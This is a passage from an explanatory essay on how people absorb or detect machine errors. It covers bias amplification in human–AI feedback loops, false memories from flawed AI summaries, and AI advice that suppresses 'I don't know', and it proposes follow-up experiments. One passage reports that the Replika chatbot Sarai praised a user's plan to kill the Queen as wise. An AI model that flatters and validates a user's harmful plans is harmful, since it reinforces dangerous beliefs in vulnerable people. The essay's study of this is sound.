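The group that only took a break improved a little, which confirms that practice explains part of the change in studies with no control group. The three trained groups improved far more. Watching someone play the game worked better than watching the video, and not significantly worse than playing. The experiment also replicated the earlier finding that playing the game reduces bias more than watching the video does.

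This supports the idea that people can learn about their own judgement from errors they didn't make. It is less clear that the errors themselves caused the learning, because observers also saw experts define the biases, explain them and recommend ways to avoid them. If the errors were instructive, people who watched a more biased player might have learnt more, or at least differently, but the observers' results had almost no correlation with how biased their player was (0.04). With only 64 observers, the study could have missed a modest relationship, but the simplest reading is that the explanations mattered more than the errors.

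The two columns also show that recognising a bias is different from avoiding it. Of the three methods, the video was the best at teaching people to spot biases in others but the least effective at reducing their own. Morewedge and colleagues had found the same immediately after training in both of their experiments. Trained people who improved more at recognition also tended to become less biased, with correlations from 0.26 in the group that played to 0.42 in the group that watched the video. But squaring those figures shows that improvement in recognition accounts for only about 7% to 18% of the variation in how much people's own bias fell. Someone who becomes expert at naming the errors in a chatbot's answers may therefore be only slightly less prone to them.

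In two shorter experiments, Yoon and colleagues taught people a single rule, to average their own estimate with another person's advice. Observation made people take more advice than practice alone did, and adding an explanation worked better still. These results are encouraging for lessons built on examples of error, provided the teacher also explains what to do instead.

### Testing whether the lesson carries over

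The best-supported claim is that people see bias more easily in a machine, at least when the bias is social and they have been told what to look for. If an explanation is included, watching errors can probably also teach people a way of checking, though the evidence for this comes from people watching other people. Each kind of error has to be examined separately to find out whether machines and people both make it. None of these studies shows that people who find errors in a machine go on to check themselves.

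The experiment by Celiktutan and colleagues would need only a small addition to test whether correcting biased ratings reduces people's own social bias. After correcting the ratings, participants would rate new listings without help, once on the same day and again two months later. Researchers would then compare the groups by how differently they rated hosts with white-sounding and African American-sounding names. One more group would correct ratings labelled as an algorithm's and then learn that the ratings were their own. If people improve only when they learn this, they need to recognise the bias as theirs. If they deny that the ratings were theirs and don't improve, blaming the algorithm is an obstacle to reducing their bias.

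Studying fabrication would require a larger experiment, with four randomly assigned groups. The first would look for false statements in a chatbot's answers. The second would look for the same false statements in answers attributed to a person. The third would answer questions from memory and receive feedback on their own false statements. The fourth would spend the same time on an unrelated task. The material would have to mix true statements with false ones, and the first three groups would receive the same advice on checking.

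The researchers would then measure the three possible results separately. They would measure distrust by the share of a chatbot's true statements that people reject, and skill at checking by how well people tell its true statements from its false ones. To test how well people judge their own beliefs, the researchers would ask them new questions without reminding them of the chatbot. People would answer from memory, state how sure they were of each answer and say where they had learnt it. The researchers would check whether people were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, and not just whether their confidence fell.

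The experiment would need about 175 people in each group, or 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.3², to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups at the usual 5% significance level. If a fifth drop out before the follow-up, as happened in the study of the video and the game, researchers should recruit about 220 per group. If the argument is right, people who studied the chatbot's errors will judge their own answers better than those who did the unrelated task. They would also have to do better than the people who looked for the same errors in a person's answers to justify studying machines in particular. A teacher with an hour to spare would most need to know how they compare with the group that got feedback on its own mistakes.

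## Picking up errors from a machine

People who look for a machine's mistakes often find them. But most people who use a chatbot or read an automatic summary aren't looking for mistakes, and in several experiments they adopted the machine's errors.

### A small bias, enlarged and passed on

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot traced a bias from people to an algorithm and then to other people. They first showed 50 participants 100 sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The bias faded with practice.

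The researchers then trained an image-recognition program on these 5,000 judgements. On 300 new sets, half of them sadder, the program answered "more sad" 65% of the time. When they trained it on the correct answers instead, it was right 96% of the time and had almost no bias.

The program enlarged the bias because favouring the more common answer helped it match its training data. Suppose 53% of the answers in the data are "sad", but the answers are unrelated to the faces. A program that says "sad" at random 53% of the time will match 0.53² + 0.47², or 50.2%, of them, while one that always says "sad" will match 53%. Glickman and Sharot tried this with random answers, and the program said "sad" every time. When they used accurate answers and switched only 3% of them, the program's bias stayed at 3 points. So the small bias grew because people's judgements were also inconsistent.

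In the last stage, 50 new participants first judged faces without the program and showed no bias, answering "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged 300 more sets. For each set they gave an answer, saw the program's answer and could change their own, which they did in 33% of the cases where the program disagreed. They also learnt to judge faces more as the program did. The share of "more sad" among their first answers, which they gave before seeing the program's answer for that set, rose from 51% in the first block of trials to 61% in the last.

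### The same chain with people in the middle

Glickman and Sharot repeated the procedure with people in place of the program. These people studied the first group's answers, then judged new sets with about the same bias as the first group. New participants who saw these people's answers did not become more biased. Glickman and Sharot also gave two other groups false information about whose answers they were seeing.

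| Who gave the answers | Who participants thought gave them | Rise in "more sad" answers | Changed answer after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Program | 6.4 points | 33% |
| Program | Person | 3.9 points | 17% |
| People | Program | 2.5 points | 32% |
| People | Person | 0.9 points (not significant) | 11% |

Participants deferred far more to answers they thought came from a program, whoever actually gave them. The bias they learnt depended on both the answers and the label. But the program was much more biased than the people it replaced (65% against 55%), so the experiment doesn't compare a machine and a person with the same bias. The second row suggests that an equally biased person would also have passed on some bias.

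Glickman and Sharot point out that it can be rational for people to learn from a program they believe is better at the task. The procedure never showed participants the right answers, so they had little chance of finding out that this program wasn't better.

In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. They worked in turn with an accurate algorithm, one that overstated the percentage by about 25 points, and one whose errors were as large on average but went randomly in both directions. Working with the biased algorithm raised people's own overestimate from 0.6 points to 2.7. In a longer follow-up with 50 people, the overestimate was 5.0 points, about a fifth of the algorithm's bias. The accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The algorithm with random errors had no clear effect on people's bias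 or accuracy.

The biased and accurate algorithms changed people's judgements by equal amounts, relative to how much such judgements normally vary. Yet people said that the accurate one had influenced them more, so they were apparently less aware of the biased one's influence.

Of the three algorithms, the one with random errors most resembles a model that gives a different birthday each time someone asks. Over many trials, such errors cancel out, so people don't learn a consistent bias from them, but this does little to protect someone who asks a chatbot once and believes the date it gives.

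A final experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When asked for pictures of a financial manager, it produced white men 85% of the time. Participants had to pick the most likely financial manager from six faces. They chose the white man 32% of the time before seeing these pictures and 38% after seeing them, three at a time for a second and a half. People who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such rise. All these measurements came soon after exposure, and Glickman and Sharot say that nobody yet knows how long the effects last.

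### From a stop sign to a yield sign

Psychologists have studied a similar kind of contamination in memory since the 1970s. In the misinformation effect, false information that people encounter after an event changes what they later report about it. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) recounts the two founding studies. In 1974, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going. People gave higher speeds when asked about cars that "smashed" into each other than about cars that "hit" each other. A week later, the "smashed" group was also more likely to remember broken glass, though the films showed none.

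In 1978, Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns reported experiments with 1,242 people who watched slides of a car hitting a pedestrian. Some of them later received information that described a stop sign as a yield sign (a give-way sign), or the reverse, and this made them less accurate at recognising what they had seen. The sign became a standard example, and *False memories to fake news* (2026), a history of the term "misinformation", notes that researchers who study political falsehoods still cite it.

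Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Tadayoshi Kohno updated the experiment in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (2026). They first asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for factual summaries of two 25-second animations in which a car hits a pedestrian. Of the 20 summaries, 19 left out the collision. The omission is remarkable, even though the sample is small and both models had stronger successors by late 2026.

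In the second part, 331 people watched one of the animations, read a summary of it one or two days later, and took a test with two options per question. They chose correctly 83.6% of the time when the summary named the right sign and 44.8% of the time when it named the wrong one, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

The researchers planted the wrong signs by editing the summaries, SmarterArticles explains, so these were not the models' own mistakes. The experiment therefore measures how a specific, plausible error affects a reader. It does not test the most common serious error in the first part, which was an omission. Someone who saw a car hit a pedestrian may well remember it even if a summary leaves it out.

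It is also unclear whether the summaries changed anyone's memory. Suppose 28% of people remembered the sign and answered correctly whatever they had read, another 39% had forgotten it or never noticed it and took their answer from the summary, and the remaining 33% guessed, with half of them guessing right. Then 83.5% (28 + 39 + 16.5) would answer correctly after an accurate summary, and 44.5% (28 + 16.5) after a misleading one. These figures almost exactly match the observed ones, even though nobody's memory has changed in this example.

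Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking people who saw a stop sign but read about a yield sign to choose between the stop sign and a third sign that nobody had mentioned. If they did as well as people who had read nothing about a sign, their memory of the stop sign would have survived. Both explanations lead to the same false testimony in court, but only one means that a machine has overwritten a memory.

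Pictures can mislead people too. The MIT study that made news in October 2026 seems to be *Synthetic Human Memories*, which Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues first released in 2024 and presented at a conference in April 2025. They showed 200 people 24 ordinary photographs of scenes such as weddings and city streets. After a short break, some people saw the originals again and others saw versions altered by AI, with changed facial expressions or added soldiers. People who saw altered versions were more likely to remember false details and more confident in their false memories.

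### Is a machine more misleading than a person?

Sim and her colleagues told some readers that an AI had written the summary and others that a person had. This is the fairest comparison available, because only the supposed author changed. According to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026), the label made no difference to how often readers accepted the error, and neither did their trust in AI or familiarity with it.

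A study often cited for the opposite view compares a chatbot with a written questionnaire. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Loftus and researchers at MIT showed people a video of a robbery and then asked some of them misleading questions, such as whether there was a security camera near where the robbers parked their car, when the robbers had no car. People who got such questions from a chatbot formed 1.7 times as many false memories as people who got them in writing, according to Deccan Herald's *AI doesn't just lie, it can make you believe it*. But a chatbot, unlike a questionnaire, replies to what people say, so the extra false memories may come from the conversation rather than the machine. The right comparison would be a human interviewer asking the same questions. Research from 2001 on human interviews had already found that confirming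 a witness's answers increases false memories.

People have also planted false memories of whole events. In the "Lost in the Mall" experiment, researchers persuaded 25% of participants that they had been lost in a shopping centre as children, and the figure was 35% in a larger replication. The AI experiments described here only altered or added details of something that people had recently seen.

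So there is little evidence that a false statement distorts memory more because it comes from a machine. The face experiment did find that people deferred more when there was a machine label, perhaps because they expected a program to be better than they were at averaging 12 faces. People may see no such reason to prefer a machine's account of a traffic accident. A more certain difference is the number of people who can be misled, since one faulty model can give the same wrong account to everyone who asks.

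### Losing the willingness to say "I don't know"

Models that have learnt to guess rather than abstain may also make their users less likely to abstain. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments that tested this with 3,132 people. Everyone answered the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the cartoon *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. Some could consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, which the researchers chose knowing that it got nearly all of these questions wrong.

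In the first two experiments, people without the model declined 36% and 44% of the questions, and people with it declined 6% and 3%. The next three experiments added a financial incentive for some participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
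|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, money and a reminder with each question | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no money, advice shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, money, advice shown automatically | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with the model answered more questions but got fewer right, so they must have missed some that they would have got right without it. Under the payment rule, someone should answer only when at least 50% sure. In the third experiment, where declining every question would have cost nothing, people without the model lost about half a cent per question on average, and people with it lost about 6 cents.

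Only the second experiment measured confidence. When no money was at stake, confidence averaged 29.6 out of 100 without the model and 75.9 with it. These averages include both right and wrong answers, but the model's users must have been confident when wrong. Only 10% of their answers were right, so even if they had rated all of those at 100, their confidence in the rest would still average about 73. Seeing an answer on a screen may make people surer, as seeing wrong letters did in Koriat's experiment, but we can't tell from the film questions whether this effect or simple trust in the model raised confidence.

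Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was nearly always wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Someone whose chatbot usually gets film questions right has a good reason to accept its answer about a turtle, and 76% confidence might be about right for such questions in general. The researchers also tried three stronger models, which all failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. They acknowledge that they haven't tested whether people stop declining to the same degree when the advice is usually correct.

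When errors cost them money, people who could choose whether to consult the model did so less often (4.53 times out of six instead of 5.27 in the third experiment) and got more answers right. They still declined to answer far less often than people without the model. The penalty made people somewhat more cautious, as a stated penalty does with the leading language models, but not cautious enough.

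### Hallucinating with a machine

In *Hallucinating with AI* (*Philosophy & Technology*, February 2026), the philosopher Lucy Osler argues that this kind of influence is better described as hallucinating *with* a chatbot, which can happen when people rely on chatbots to remember and think. This differs from the usual picture, in which a chatbot hallucinates *at* people by producing a false statement that they may or may not believe.

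The argument starts from distributed cognition, the view that thinking can be spread across a person and their tools. Its best-known example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease whom Andy Clark and David Chalmers invented in 1998. Otto keeps addresses in a notebook that he consults constantly, and Clark and Chalmers count the notebook as part of his memory. Osler treats this as a matter of degree: the more a person uses and trusts a tool, and the more closely it is adapted to them, the more it is part of their thinking.

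Osler then gives Otto a chatbot that stores his past conversations. When asked for Otto's favourite places in New York, it lists a "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art", which doesn't exist, and perhaps includes a generated photograph of him there. If the chatbot is part of how Otto remembers, the error is a fault in his own remembering as well as a false report.

In Osler's second kind of case, the false belief starts with the user. In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. For weeks he had discussed the plan with Sarai, a companion chatbot made by Replika. When he said that he was an assassin, the chatbot replied that it was impressed, and it described his plan as wise. Osler argues that Sarai served as a tool for working out the plan and also, unlike a notebook, as something like another person who confirmed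 that his beliefs were real.

The experiments support part of this. People do take errors from a machine into their own memory and judgement, and sometimes become more confident as they do. But they did this after reading a single summary, which by Osler's own criteria is hardly part of anyone's thinking, and Loftus got the same effect with a leading question. The participants who judged faces carried the program's bias into answers they gave before seeing the program's answers. That looks like an error passing from a machine to a person, the simpler picture that Osler wants to go beyond.

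The case of Chail depends on mutual reinforcement, which none of these experiments tests. The bias in faces went from one group of people to a program and then to a different group, and the false memories began with an error that researchers had planted. Chail was also psychotic, so his case alone can't show how much the chatbot added. Osler uses "hallucination" loosely and says the argument could be read as one about delusions. But a delusion persists despite clear contrary evidence, and these experiments don't show what happens when people are shown such evidence.

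An experiment on the second kind of case would start with mistakes that people make unprompted about a video. One group would discuss their account with a chatbot that agreed with everything, a second would discuss it with a chatbot that asked how they knew, and a third would write it in a notebook. A fourth group would talk to a person who agreed with everything, to test whether a chatbot has any special effect. If Osler is right, agreement should make people hold on to their mistakes more firmly than writing in a notebook does, even after they watch the video again.

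### When contact with errors corrects people

Participants in one study recognised racial bias in an algorithm's ratings of Airbnb hosts, while participants in another learnt a program's bias about faces. Studies like these differed in three ways, each of which probably matters.

Whether people pick up a machine's error depends partly on whether anyone points it out. Participants in the Airbnb study were told what the bias was before they were asked to look for it. Telling people only that a machine produced something made no difference to readers of the accident summaries, and it made people judging faces more deferential. A general notice that a text is AI-generated is therefore unlikely to protect readers much, but a note that the summary may have the road sign wrong might.

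Feedback also matters. The training game that reduced people's biases told them how biased they had been. In the face experiment, participants learnt from the program's responses because they got no other feedback on their answers. An accurate algorithm improves judgement in the same way that a biased one harms it, and good summaries help too. In *Generating the Past* (2025), Karell, Shu and colleagues found that people recalled more facts about historical events after reading AI-generated summaries than after reading human-written ones.

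The third is whether people are checking the machine or relying on it. Li and Fan's participants, who made an algorithm's predictions less biased, were checking because the researchers paid them to. The people answering film questions wanted an answer, and paying them for accuracy only partly shifted them towards checking. The design of the tool can also help. Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Me What I Missed*, had people use GPT while recalling a robbery video. Among those whose version guided them through the task, how clear the memory felt more closely matched how much they recalled.

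Checking also requires a source to check against. A police officer who has only memory to compare with a summary of an incident may end up agreeing with the summary, as many of the people who watched the animation did. An officer who has the recording can look at the sign again. Sim and colleagues conclude that a human reviewer may absorb a machine's errors instead of correcting them, and the risk is greatest when the summary replaces the recording. Officers who write down what they remember before reading the summary would at least preserve an account that the machine had not influenced.

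These comparisons are between studies that used different tasks, so they can't show how much each condition contributes. The face experiment could be adapted to find out. Some participants would learn beforehand that the program leans towards "sad", some would see the right answers after each set, some would earn money for catching the program's errors, and others would get combinations of these. All participants would then judge new faces alone, on the same day and again some weeks later.
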